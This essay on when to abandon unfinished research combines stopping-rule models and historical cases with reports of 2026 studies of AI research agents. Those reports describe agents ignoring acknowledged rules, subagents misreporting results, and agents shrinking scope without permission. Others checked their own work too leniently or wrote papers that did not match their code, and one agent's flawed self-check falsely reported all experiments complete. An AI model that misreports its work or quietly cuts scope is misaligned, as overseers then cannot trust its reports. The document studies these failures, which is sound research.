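Stopping a project early does less harm when an agent is doing the work, because a manager can save the agent's files and restart later, but only if somebody goes back to the stopped projects. A laboratory that loses its grant may also lose its staff, which makes a mistaken stop much harder to reverse.

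The maze result needs the least adjustment because the evolved controllers, like AI agents, had no careers. A reviewer who scores half-finished work by its distance from the goal can discard the right line of work, however the agent was trained. That is a reason to limit what a reviewer may decide on day 2, but a reviewer who spots a bug in the test data that day could still save the agent four days of work on a false lead by reporting it at once.

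## Telling a dead end from a slow start

Supporters of the four approaches disagree about whether it is worse to stop a project that is only starting slowly or to continue one that is a dead end. Funders such as ARPA-E worry mainly about paying for dead ends, while the economists who favour giving researchers long stretches of freedom worry more about stopping slow starts. But a reviewer may be unable to tell which mistake they are at risk of making, because a dead end and a slow start can look the same for a long time.

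Nintil compares telling a dead end from a slow start to the halting problem in computing. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. Funders get around this problem by setting a time limit, but someone still has to decide what a lack of results means.

### A plant that kept failing

In 1997 the American company Cleveland Cliffs and the German firm Lurgi began building the first plant to use Circored, a process that turns iron ore into iron briquettes with hot, pressurised hydrogen. *Management of Novel Projects under Conditions of High Uncertainty* (De Meyer, Loch and Pich, 2006) describes the plant's startup. A first run at lower pressure and temperature went very well in February 1999, but then one part after another failed. Before each repair the team spent days cooling the plant and removing the explosive hydrogen,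 and afterwards it had to reheat everything.

For more than a year, the project manager kept telling the board that an unexpected problem had come up but that the team would fix it this time. The project got new leaders in spring 2000, and by March 2001 the plant was running successfully. Competitors never got their own technologies to work.

Closing the plant in spring 2000 would have been a false stop, although the board had good reason to doubt the manager's promises. Each time the team solved a problem, the next one appeared further along the process, which pointed towards a slow start. Repeated failures at the same point would have been more worrying. This pattern is easier to see in hindsight, however, and nobody knew in 2000 how many problems were left.

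### Lakatos, Feyerabend and the time limit

Two philosophers of science, Imre Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend, argued about the same problem on a much larger scale. In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos proposed judging a whole research programme, a series of theories that share the same core ideas. When a prediction fails, scientists keep the core ideas and change the assumptions around them. For example, if a planet strays from the orbit that Newton's laws predict, they can look for another body pulling on it. The programme is progressing if it keeps predicting new facts with some success, and degenerating if it only explains facts after other people have found them.

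A reviewer can use this distinction on a small project. Suppose the hospital agent finds that attention does not spread out when accuracy falls, then proposes that it spreads out only in tables with more than a thousand patients. If the agent uses this idea to predict which of twenty new data sets will show the effect, and is mostly right, the change was progress. If the new condition only excludes the data sets that did not fit the original hypothesis, the agent has explained away a failure.

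But Lakatos did not think scientists could decide when to give up from the distinction alone. He thought they should not expect progress at every step, and that a programme lagging badly "may still stage a comeback".

Feyerabend objected in *Consolations for the Specialist* that standards like these have practical force only if they come with a time limit, since an apparent decline may be the start of a long advance. But any particular limit looks arbitrary, because a scientist who has been allowed to wait can always ask to wait a little longer.

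Lakatos replied that judging a programme is different from telling people what to do. He held that scientists may rationally stick with a degenerating programme if they admit how badly it is doing, because taking a risk is irrational only when people deceive themselves about it. He also wanted scientists to keep a public record of how rival programmes were doing. But he said that journals should refuse to publish papers from degenerating programmes and research foundations should refuse to fund them. This is advice about what to do, and a scientist who needs a laboratory would in effect have to stop. Lakatos conceded that such decisions take common sense and that there must be a way to appeal against them.

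Research on why groups differ in their average IQ scores shows why appeals matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, Lakatos encouraged a 1974 paper in which Urbach concluded that the programme explaining the differences by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. In 1987 Flynn reported that people were scoring much higher than their parents and grandparents had. Heredity could not explain these gains, and the environmental programme took the lead. A foundation that had followed Lakatos's advice in 1974 would have cut off funding for a programme that recovered thirteen years later.

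The encyclopedia describes Feyerabend's dilemma as an open problem for Lakatos's method. A supervisor's problem is easier than a philosopher's, because the supervisor is spending a budget. A time limit is less arbitrary if it is based on what another day would cost and is likely to achieve.

### A rule for when to stop

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) models this kind of choice as a slot machine with two arms. One arm pays a known amount. The other pays out at random times if it is good and never pays if it is bad. One example in the paper is a new drug that may be better than the existing one or little better than a placebo. Doctors become more pessimistic the longer the new drug produces no cures, but in the simplest case a single cure shows that it works.

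The calculation is easiest when success comes only once and ends the work. It needs four numbers, invented here:

- *p0*, the chance at the start that the line of work can succeed at all: 0.5
- *r*, the rate of success per day if it can: 0.2, so a workable line takes five days on average
- *V*, the value of success: 100
- *c*, the cost of a day's work: 5

After *t* days without success, the chance that the line is workable has fallen to

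p = p0·e^(−rt) / (p0·e^(−rt) + 1 − p0)

The term e^(−rt) is the chance that a workable line has not succeeded after *t* days. The top of the fraction is the chance that the line is workable but has not succeeded yet. The bottom adds the chance that it is a dead end, which never succeeds. With these numbers, *p* falls from 50% to 45% after one day, 40% after two and 31% after four.

A little more work yields an average of *r* × *p* × *V* per day, so the worker should stop when this falls to *c*. This happens at *p* = 5 / (0.2 × 100) = 0.25, after about 5.5 days. The worker can then tell anyone who asks to wait a little longer that the next day's work will probably be worth less than it costs.

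Following the rule does not prevent false stops. Of 100 such lines, 50 are workable and 33 of those succeed within 5.5 days. The worker stops the other 67, of which 17 would have succeeded eventually. One stopped line in four was therefore workable, even though the worker made the best possible use of the evidence. Stopping earlier or later would be worse overall:

| Stop after | Successes per 100 lines | Workable lines stopped | Days spent on dead ends | Value minus cost |
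|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 16 | 34 | 100 | 736 |
| 5.5 days | 33 | 17 | 275 | 1,127 |
| 10 days | 43 | 7 | 500 | 742 |

Waiting until day 10 would save ten of the 17 workable lines, but all 50 dead ends would also run for another four and a half days.

In the version that Keller and colleagues analyse, a good method keeps producing rewards after its first success, so the worker should persist for longer. Suppose the existing method earns 5 a day, the new one earns an average of 20 a day if it is good, and future earnings lose 2% of their value with each day's delay. With the same starting odds and success rate, the worker should continue until the chance that the new method is good has fallen to 3%, which takes about 17 days. A discovery that opens up further research also keeps producing rewards, so a manager who counts only the first paper will give up on such work too soon.

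The model also covers several people working on the same question. The amount of work that justifies giving up depends on the starting and stopping odds, so five agents working on one line could do 5.5 days' work in just over a day. This assumes that their attempts are independent, but five copies of one AI model may repeat each other's mistakes. Separate teams each have a reason to let the others do the experimental work, so together they give up too early. A manager who directs all the agents can avoid this.

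### How strong a test must be

The worker in this example learns only from the passage of time. A test can provide evidence sooner. Suppose the worker runs one on day 2, when *p* is 40%, and that it comes out positive for 80% of workable lines and 30% of dead ends. Compare it with a weak test that is positive for 55% of workable lines and 45% of dead ends:

| Test on day 2 | Chance the line is workable after a positive result | After a negative result | What to do after a negative result |
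|---|---|---|---|
| 80% against 30% | 64% | 16% | Stop |
| 55% against 45% | 45% | 35% | Continue for up to 2.5 more days |

A negative result lowers the odds as much as six more days without success if it comes from the stronger test, but only as much as one more day if it comes from the weak test.

The stronger test reduces both kinds of error. Of 100 lines, 38 would succeed instead of 33, the worker would stop 12 workable lines instead of 17, and dead ends would take up 226 days instead of 275. Changing the stopping date can only reduce one error by increasing the other. Each test would be worth running even if it took as much as a day and a half of work.

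If the worker stopped a line whenever the weak test was negative, as some research agents have done, only 27 lines would succeed, fewer than with no test at all.

Stopping early also requires a more accurate test than stopping late, because by then the lack of success is itself evidence of a dead end. If a test is equally accurate for workable lines and dead ends, it must be right 75% of the time for a negative result to justify stopping at the very start, 67% on day 2 and 57% on day 4.

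These percentages refer to the whole line of work, which makes a strong test harder to design than it sounds. Suppose the hospital agent's line is "some signal inside the model reveals a loss of accuracy", and it tests attention. The experiment gives a positive result nine times in ten if attention reveals the loss, and one time in twenty if it doesn't. But even if the line is workable, there may be only a 50% chance that attention is the right signal. The test would then be positive only about 48% of the time when the line is workable. A negative result on day 2 would leave a 27% chance that the line was workable, just above the stopping point. So a careful experiment can justify dropping attention without justifying an end to the search for a signal.

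### Where the numbers come from

The rule also assumes that success is equally likely on every day of work. The Circored plant could not have succeeded on its first day of full operation, because the team first had to find and fix a series of faults. Someone who applied the rule literally would have seen no chance of success that day and stopped at once. When work proceeds in steps, a reviewer can learn more from which steps the team has completed, provided that dead ends rarely get that far.

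Another weakness is that the answer depends heavily on the starting odds. If *p0* were 30% instead of 50%, the worker should stop after 1.3 days, and if it were 70%, after 9.7 days. Few managers could justify choosing 30%, 50% or 70% over the other two for an idea that nobody has tried.

De Meyer and colleagues argue that in novel projects, people may not even know which things could go wrong. The Circored team had listed risks in detail and estimated the damage each might do. Hardly any of the listed problems occurred, and most of the problems that did occur were not on the lists. De Meyer and colleagues think such lists can give a team false confidence that it has dealt with every risk. A precise stopping date could also give a team false confidence.

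Past projects would be the natural source of better numbers, but stopping a project early prevents some of the evidence from being collected. A funder that always stops on day 5 never learns how many lines of research would have succeeded on day 8. Its accounts show every false continuation but no false stops. It could estimate how many false stops it makes by randomly choosing a few projects it had decided to stop and letting them continue. That would cost money, though less for a supervisor of AI agents than for a funder of laboratories.

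For these reasons, the rule is more useful for checking a decision than for making one. If a reviewer wants to stop on day 2, the manager can ask what starting odds and what quality of test would justify stopping. If the answer is a 20% chance at the start, the manager can then ask why the project was approved.

### What else the worker could do

Researchers deciding whether to spend another day on an idea should weigh it against the value of spending that day on the best alternative. Lakatos also thought that scientists should judge a research programme against its rivals.

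Business-school professors Tsetlin, McCardle and Winkler modelled a researcher who can always drop a project and look for a new one. They report in INSEAD Knowledge's *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project* that if a project's chance of success is below about 50%, the best time to stop depends mainly on how quickly the researcher finds new projects and how quickly successful projects succeed, and hardly at all on the chance of success itself.

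The starting odds mattered a great deal in the earlier calculation because it kept the alternative's value fixed. But if ideas in a field rarely work, the researcher's next idea will probably fail too, so there is less to gain by switching.

As a simplified example, suppose a researcher takes a day to find each new idea, workable ideas again take five days on average, and the goal is as many successes as possible over a long career. If one idea in ten is workable, the researcher should drop any idea that hasn't succeeded after 3.0 days. If half are workable, the limit rises only to 3.9 days. The time needed to find ideas matters more. If one idea in ten is workable and each takes three days to find, the limit is 4.8 days.

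This result helps when the odds are unknown, since people usually know their own speed better than an untried idea's chance of success. It applies less well to the hospital agent, which has only six days and needs only one success.

### Several lines at once

The hospital agent could also divide its six days between several ideas. Suppose each has a 50% chance of being workable and they succeed or fail independently. The last column assumes that the agent must spend half a day setting up each one:

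| Ideas | Days for each | Chance that at least one succeeds | With half a day's setup for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 35% | 33% |
| 2 | 3 | 40% | 35% |
| 3 | 2 | 42% | 34% |
| 6 | 1 | 43% | 25% |

Dividing the time among several ideas helps because the first day on a new idea is more likely to succeed than the sixth day on an old one. But the gains are small, and the time spent setting up each idea soon cancels them. The gains also depend on the ideas being independent. If every idea needs the new patients' data to contain some trace of the lost accuracy, they will all fail when it contains none. Parkkali's (2024) master's thesis on research funding, *Risk-informed project selection for developing breakthrough technologies*, describes a similar danger for national programmes whose projects all depend on the state of one industry.

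A supervisor with more computing power could give each idea to a separate agent. Management scholars call this selectionism, which means pursuing several approaches independently and choosing the best one afterwards. The alternative is trial-and-error learning, in which a team follows one approach and changes it as new information arrives.

Sommer and Loch (2004), in *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*, used a simulation to compare selectionism, which makes several attempts in parallel, with learning. They modeled a project as a search for high ground in a rugged landscape, where a team that only climbs may end up on a minor hill. When the team knew which factors mattered, a more complex project justified more parallel attempts. When some factors were unforeseeable, more complexity could justify fewer attempts, because each trial then revealed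 less about how the result would perform in practice. If the team could not test its work in realistic conditions, learning did better than selectionism.

The hospital agent is close to this last case. It can test an alarm on changes it has created itself, but the true outcomes for new patients arrive late or never. Eight agents might produce eight alarms that do well on artificial changes, with no good way to choose the one that would work in the hospital.

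In *Managing Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies*, Sommer, Loch and Dong (2009) tested such predictions on 58 startups in Shanghai. They found that the better of the two approaches depended on the business's combination of uncertainty and complexity.

### Starting many and dropping most

Selectionism takes fewer resources if a supervisor drops the weaker lines along the way. According to *Fostering breakthrough technologies* (Vilkkumaa et al., 2015), a funder that wants as many exceptional projects as possible should start a large number and abandon most of them later, while one that wants the highest total value should start fewer and support them for a long time.

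These goals conflict most when first impressions are very unreliable but reviewers' judgements improve soon after work begins. According to Parkkali, starting many projects is costly partly because the funder has to pay for more evaluations and loses what it spent on the abandoned projects, some of which would have added usefully to knowledge without being breakthroughs.

Nintil objects that researchers may stop proposing slow, ambitious projects to such a funder. The objection is weaker when a supervisor assigns the ideas to AI agents, but the supervisor still needs early judgements that improve quickly, and exploratory work may not provide them.

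Machine-learning researchers often prune in this way when they choose settings for training a model. In a method called successive halving, they try many settings briefly, drop the worse half, give the rest twice as long and repeat. A supervisor could do the same with eight lines of research:

| Round | Lines | Days for each | Agent-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
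| 4 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | | 15 for the winner | 32 |

Running all eight lines for 15 days would take 120 agent-days, so halving saves almost three-quarters of the work.

The saving is worthwhile only if the best line survives all three cuts. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each cut, it reaches the last round 73% of the time. At 80%, that falls to 51%. If the early scores contain no information, its chance is one in eight, the same as if the supervisor had picked a line at random at the start. This would happen in the stopping example above, where a workable line and a dead end look the same until the workable one succeeds.

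Halving does even worse when the lines that start slowly finish best. Suppose the supervisor scores each line by the share of harmful changes its alarm catches. These are invented results for three of the eight lines:

| Line | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 7 | Day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting a published detector | 30% | 38% | 42% | 44% |
| Measuring attention | 22% | 30% | 36% | 38% |
| Building a new kind of signal | 5% | 15% | 45% | 70% |

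The published detector starts well because most of its development is already done. The new signal scores badly while the agent is still writing the code to measure it. If it is among the bottom four on day 1, the supervisor drops it and may end up with an alarm that catches 44% of harmful changes. The method appears to have worked because nobody finds out that another line would have reached 70%. The maze program discarded promising robot controllers in the same way.

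A shorter deadline makes this more likely. To fit the same four rounds into six days, the supervisor would have to make the first cut after less than ten hours, when some agents might still be collecting data.

The supervisor could protect slow starters by cutting lines later. If all eight lines ran for seven days and the best two continued to day 15, the new signal would be among those kept. This would take 72 agent-days, more than twice as many as halving but well below 120. Waiting only until day 3 would take 48 agent-days, but the new signal would still be at 15% and the supervisor would probably drop it. To choose between these plans, the supervisor would need to know roughly how long a slow start lasts.

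## What research agents did under gates and commitment periods

The stopping calculation assumed that a worker would continue until the stopping rule was met, but AI research agents often give up on an idea much sooner. In 2026, two groups tried to make agents explore for longer, one with a phase gate and the other with a commitment period, and recorded what the agents did.

### Two unpublished questions

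Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The two papers' authors had spent months on the questions, so they could judge the agents' papers closely.

One question was how to build an alarm for prior-fitted networks. Kirgis and colleagues call this the TabPFN question, after a well-known network of this type, and the hospital example is based on it. The other question, which they call Personas, was whether researchers can break a chatbot's personality down into traits, such as formality and cheerfulness, and control each one by adjusting the numbers inside the model. For Personas, the agent had to invent a method, find out whether the traits were independent, and test whether they affected some behaviour it had not trained.

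Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic. They ran in OpenClaw, software that lets a model use tools and hand parts of a job to subagents. They could always check how much time and money they had left. The original deadline was five days, but both agents still rated their own drafts a "weak reject", so the team gave them a sixth day to improve them.

### A gate that the agents could waive

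Agents in the pilot runs committed to an approach too quickly, so Kirgis and colleagues put a gate between exploring and writing. During the first 48 hours, an agent could start its paper only if a subagent rated its exploration as sufficient.

The gate did little to prolong exploration:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Planned about 42 hours of exploration, settled on a method after 5 | Rejected six approaches within 14 hours, settled on its main finding about 40 hours early |
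| Time left before the original deadline | More than 100 hours | More than 100 hours |
| Share of its $3,000 used by the end | Just over a third | About 40% |

The Personas agent had planned to compare three methods. It tried the first, got some basic positive results and ignored the other two. The TabPFN agent tried all its ideas and rejected every one.

Both agents started with their most ambitious idea and tested it on data sets that were too small or too artificial to give a conclusive result. An agent that works down its list with such weak tests will tend to end up with its least ambitious idea, and Kirgis and colleagues saw this happen repeatedly.

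The gate controlled when an agent could start writing, but an agent could stop looking for alternatives before then. The TabPFN agent was still exploring on the second day, yet it tried no new approach after the first 14 hours. The exception also required no outside approval, because the subagent that could grant it worked for the agent.

A stricter gate might also have failed if it had depended on the agents to remember it. They acknowledged the rules about exploration early on and later ignored them. They also exceeded the paper's length limit, and only one used the review that the team had bought for each agent. Kirgis and colleagues think agents lose track of instructions over several days, as the software repeatedly condenses the record of their work.

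### Fifteen reviews without an acceptance

A subagent acted as a referee for the agents, seeing only the finished paper and a conference review form. In about fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

Its criticisms were often good. It told the TabPFN agent that the failure of "six hand-designed statistics" did not show that nothing inside the model would help, which was also the human reviewer's main objection. But it listed the serious faults alongside many small ones, and the agents treated them as equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims. David Africa, who co-wrote the original Personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

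Both agents also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool that was their most lenient critic. It recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which examined the same tool, warns against trusting it alone.

It is unclear how well the subagent could tell good research from bad, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The subagent was also too generous, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the human experts thought were much worse.

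The original authors gave the Personas paper 2 out of 6, a reject, and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject. Africa called the choice of experiments "bizarre" and said the traits seemed hand-picked. The paper also conceded that adjusting the model's weights worked no better than an existing steering method when both had the same capacity.

The TabPFN paper made two negative claims. The first was that some losses of accuracy leave no trace for an alarm to detect, which the invented hospital agent had concluded on day 3. The second was that looking inside the model gives no advantage in detecting other harmful changes. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the second claim "proof by example", because the agent had tried a few signals and concluded that none could work.

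Nguyen had experience with similar signals and agreed that the ones the agent tried don't work, so the agent was probably right to drop them, even though its tests were weak. But it wrongly took several failed signals as proof that the whole line of work would fail, and then spent the remaining days defending that conclusion.

The agents did much better at the practical work. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed faults in rented computers. Their literature reviews impressed both sets of authors, who also said the agents' first ideas resembled their own. The team found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results to make their papers more persuasive. Subagents did misreport results five times, but the main agent caught each case.

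### The same question with another model

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's own Codex software. If this agent stopped with time and money left, the software had another copy of the model review the paper and then set the agent to work again.

The new agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It moved between hypotheses for most of that time and began testing one on a larger scale only after most of the money was gone. It found a real data set in which the population had changed, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But it too ended with underpowered experiments and a negative finding, and Kirgis and colleagues judged that it had made no new contribution.

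The two TabPFN agents mismanaged their budgets in opposite ways. A rule such as "explore for 48 hours" would have left the first with most of its money unspent and the second with almost none left. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have a poor sense of what they can do in an hour, because they learned from text written by people, who work much more slowly.

The study is limited to two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team, was also an author of the original TabPFN paper. The agents had no option to report that they had nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative paper. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close, which they disclose as a possible bias.

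The study also does not measure the effect of the gate. The runs without a gate were pilots in which the model did not use extended reasoning, so any difference could have come from that. The team's collaborators disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or became stuck on their early conclusions.

### A commitment that the agents could not waive

Some outside experts thought the agents had too few guardrails and that tighter constraints would solve part of the problem, according to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report on the study. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tried much tighter constraints.

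They used Station, an environment they had built earlier, in which six agents run experiments, exchange messages and publish papers in a shared archive. Three of the agents used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two used Claude Opus 4.8 and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A run lasted 300 "ticks", and in each tick every agent received one message from the environment and gave one response.

After an introductory period, each agent had to write a research proposal that explained why a serious human researcher would care about the question, gave a rough timetable and promised to stay with the chosen direction for at least 60 ticks. An agent that wanted to leave sooner had to ask the Supervisor, a GPT agent instructed to refuse almost every such request. Changing direction was justified only if the work had become impossible, for example because essential software was unavailable. After a failed experiment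 or a bug, the agent had to dig deeper, fix the bug or try another version of the same idea. After 60 ticks, the agent could extend its commitment or propose something new.

The Supervisor mainly kept agents from giving up, unlike the reviewer at an ordinary phase gate. It met each agent every 10 or 20 ticks to hear what the agent had done and planned to do next, but could not suggest research directions. It also couldn't run experiments or publish papers, so having a supervisor left Station with five researchers instead of six.

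The agents also had to pause every 50 ticks for "Meta Reflection". The system switched the agent's model to GPT-5.5 for three turns and prompted it to review the agent's work as an outside human expert. In one prompt, the model had to check whether the agent was dropping directions after a few failed experiments or was stuck on a futile method. The agent then decided for itself what to change, so this was not quite a checkpoint review.

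### Finding what the original authors had found

Du and Chung took three questions from papers that another leading AI conference, ICLR, had selected for talks. They gave the agents the questions and the necessary models or software, but withheld the papers and disabled web access. Before any runs, they broke each paper's main findings into a list of 10 to 12 items. An AI grader counted how many of these appeared, with evidence, in the agents' final report. An author of one of the papers checked 66 of the grader's judgements without knowing which system had written each report, and agreed with 64.

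For comparison, Du and Chung gave the same questions to two other research systems, Codex Multiagent-v2 and AI Scientist-v2, with at least as much time for running experiments. They tried AI Scientist-v2 with three different models. Each figure is an average of three runs:

| Question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an AI that plays a box-pushing game form plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
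| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do simple networks with a memory store information over time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Station did much better on every question. But it differed from the other systems in many other ways, such as combining models from three companies and letting agents read one another's papers. To test the Supervisor and Meta Reflection, Du and Chung removed both and ran the box-pushing question three more times. Recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, about two of the eleven findings.

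This is evidence that the two mechanisms help, but they explain only about a third of Station's lead over the best competing system on that question. Without them, Station still recovered three times as many findings as that system. Du and Chung did not remove the mechanisms separately, so the improvement could come from the commitment period, the reflection or the combination. The size of the effect is also uncertain because there were only three runs on a single question.

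Findings that depended on earlier ones dropped the most. To show that the game-playing AI used its plans, an agent first had to locate a plan inside the network, then alter it and see whether the AI behaved differently. Without gates and commitment periods, agents tended to keep locating things without going on to alter them.

Other measurements are less convincing. The average project lasted about a fifth longer with the mechanisms (67.0 ticks) than without them (55.5), but agents with no commitment period already stayed with a direction for almost as long as the rule required. The TabPFN agent, by contrast, dropped all six of its approaches in about the first tenth of its time.

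Du and Chung also report that after 71.7% of the 92 pauses for Meta Reflection, agents ran experiments that deepened or checked their existing work. The Supervisor would have stopped most agents from doing anything else. The figure is weak evidence that reflection made agents more persistent, because there is no count for agents that had a Supervisor but did not pause to reflect.

One example suggests that Meta Reflection improved what the agents did. An agent had been studying how the game-playing AI processed walls, which never move and have little to do with planning. After Meta Reflection, the agent applied the same method to the boxes that the AI had to push. A commitment period should leave room for an agent to change what it studies while keeping its method.

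Results from partway through the runs also complicate the case for persistence. Station had recovered 61.2% of the findings on average by tick 100, and only 62.7% by tick 300. Agents work alone for the first 20 ticks before the Supervisor takes proposals, so none could have completed more than one 60-tick commitment by tick 100. After tick 100, the agents may have been finding things that weren't on the lists, or they may have run out of useful ideas.

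### The pull of easy questions

Part of the problem is that agents with no score to guide them may choose questions that are easy to investigate and then persuade themselves that the answers are important. Du and Chung call this the "streetlight effect", after the story of someone who searches for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

The scores for different kinds of finding fit this description. On the question about language models, Station recovered every finding about whether the simple structure exists, but only 18.5% of those about how it could be used. On the question about memory, the original authors wanted to explain how networks store and forget information. Many agents instead tried to make the networks remember better, perhaps because they could measure their progress. This was a reasonable thing to study, so neither the Supervisor nor Meta Reflection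 would necessarily have discouraged it.

An author of the box-pushing paper also rated 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings. The author scored 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5 and commented that they focused on minor details that would reveal little about the main question. These ratings may reflect one person's taste, and an author who has published on the question may prefer their own approach to it, but such a large majority of low scores is still a bad sign.

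The commitment period protected hard questions when agents chose them, but it could also make this problem worse. The Supervisor had instructions to approve most initial proposals without looking hard at how original they were, so an agent that proposed a trivial question could have to spend at least 60 ticks on it, a fifth of the run.

Other studies from late 2026 also suggest that agents are better at investigating questions than at choosing them. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. Two AI reviewers gave the papers high marks for correctness but lower ones for novelty and generality. In 19 of 20 reviews, they thought a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI models with a leading political scientist. The newest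 models designed better studies than the scientist's published ones, but mostly failed to choose better questions. But Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses that conclude AI's taste in experiments now exceeds that of human experts.

Station did better on one of two further questions for which Du and Chung had no finished paper to use as an answer. That question was about "subliminal learning", in which one AI model picks up another's preference, such as a liking for cats, by training on lists of numbers the other produced. The agents noticed that this stopped working when the trained part of the model was too large, looked for the reason, and found that they could restore the effect by training only the model's early layers. Du and Chung believe this fix is new, and confirmed that it also works for preferences for four other animals.

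Here the agents followed an observation through to an explanation and a remedy, which is what the commitment period is meant to encourage. But Du and Chung ran the agents on this question only once, without a comparison, and picked out the interesting findings themselves. The agents' first observation matched a paper that human researchers had written at about the same time. That agreement didn't guarantee that the finding would last, since another researcher later found that the effect disappears with better-chosen training settings.

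### Comparing the two studies

Both groups found that agents left hard questions too early, and they tried similar remedies. Kirgis and colleagues let a subagent waive the gate, and the agents still settled early. Du and Chung let a Supervisor decide whether to release an agent. The Supervisor did no research of its own and had strict instructions to refuse, and agents stayed with their directions for longer. This suggests that such a rule works only if the agent and its subagents can't waive it, but the studies differed in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence.

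A longer commitment would not have fixed everything that went wrong for Kirgis and colleagues. The TabPFN agent gave up too easily on its ideas, abandoning six in 14 hours, and a commitment period might have made it test some of them properly. It then built a paper from their failure and held on to the negative conclusion too long, through ten rounds of rejection. A commitment to that conclusion would have kept the agent from dropping it. To prevent both problems, a supervisor has to know whether the agent is deciding to abandon an idea or to keep a conclusion.

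The two scoring methods also measured different things. Kirgis and colleagues had authors review the agents' papers and judge whether the work was good enough to publish. Du and Chung measured how much of a known answer the agents had found. A report could contain most of the findings on a list and still be a poor paper, so Station's 62.7% doesn't contradict the two rejections.

Du and Chung's lists came from finished papers. Their items, like the lemmas in a published proof, make sense as steps because the work is already complete. The lists are useful for comparing research systems, but nobody supervising work on an unanswered question would have one. Under these lists, a system also gets no credit for a discovery that the original authors missed, and its persistence counts as a success only when it leads to what they found.

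The choice of papers raises two further doubts. Chung co-wrote the box-pushing paper, which provided the only test of the Supervisor and Meta Reflection. The paper also came out in April 2025, and some of the models were trained on material up to January 2026, so their training data may have included it. Du and Chung reply that the competing systems, which used models from the same companies, recovered little of the paper. They also required experimental evidence for every finding, so a memorized answer would not have been enough.

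### Results with newer models

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with more papers and newer models. Other groups have already tested such models on open questions, though without a commitment period.

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, for 15 unpublished ideas that followed up their own papers. About half were exploratory, such as finding out where a method breaks down. The scientists also set conditions that a successful paper would have to meet, which the agents could read before they started. This avoids relying on a finished answer, but the conditions apply to the final paper, not the steps on the way.

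Nine models each attempted all 15 ideas with no time limit. If a model stopped early, the researchers restarted it up to five times and asked it to check its own work. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. That is a severe standard, since missing a single required file was enough to fail, and the newer models came much closer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the conditions specific to each idea, compared with 60% for Claude Opus 4.8, the model that Kirgis and colleagues had used. (GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, so it was marking its own work as well as its rivals'.)

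The older problems persisted. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts. In 34 of them, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but described the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of returning to the problem. In 21, it reduced the scope of the work without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison. In 58, it was too lenient in checking its own work.

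An agent can accidentally weaken its own checkpoint. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two settings, but its schedule included only one of the settings. It then wrote a program to check that the experiments were complete, but based it on the schedule instead of the plan. The program reported that all 41 experiments had finished, although the agent had never scheduled the four planned for the other setting. The agent relied on this result in later reviews of its work.

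Lee and colleagues also found that, across attempts by the same model, run time had almost no relation to the quality of the paper. Harder ideas may take longer, so this doesn't show that extra time is useless. But it is a reason to doubt that a minimum period would improve an agent's work if the agent had no better idea of how to use the time.

The agents were also less honest than those in the earlier study. Lee and colleagues found that 114 of the 135 papers failed their integrity checks, most often because the paper did not match the code or the recorded results. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing, while all 15 papers by Claude Opus 4.8 failed. Kirgis and colleagues had told their main agent to double-check its subagents' reports, which may explain part of the difference. They were also looking for deliberate deception, whereas the checks by Lee and colleagues caught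 careless errors too.

Earlier agents also gave up early. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) reported that an agent based on GPT-5, an older model, was impatient and overconfident in weak hypotheses. These studies usually can't show whether an abandoned idea would have worked.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Claude Fable 5.1 appeared to remember the published method and tried to build it, but gave up after several failed experiments. Since the method works, this was a false stop. The agent had more reason than most to persist because it was trying to reproduce a published success.

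## Whether a reviewer can judge unfinished research

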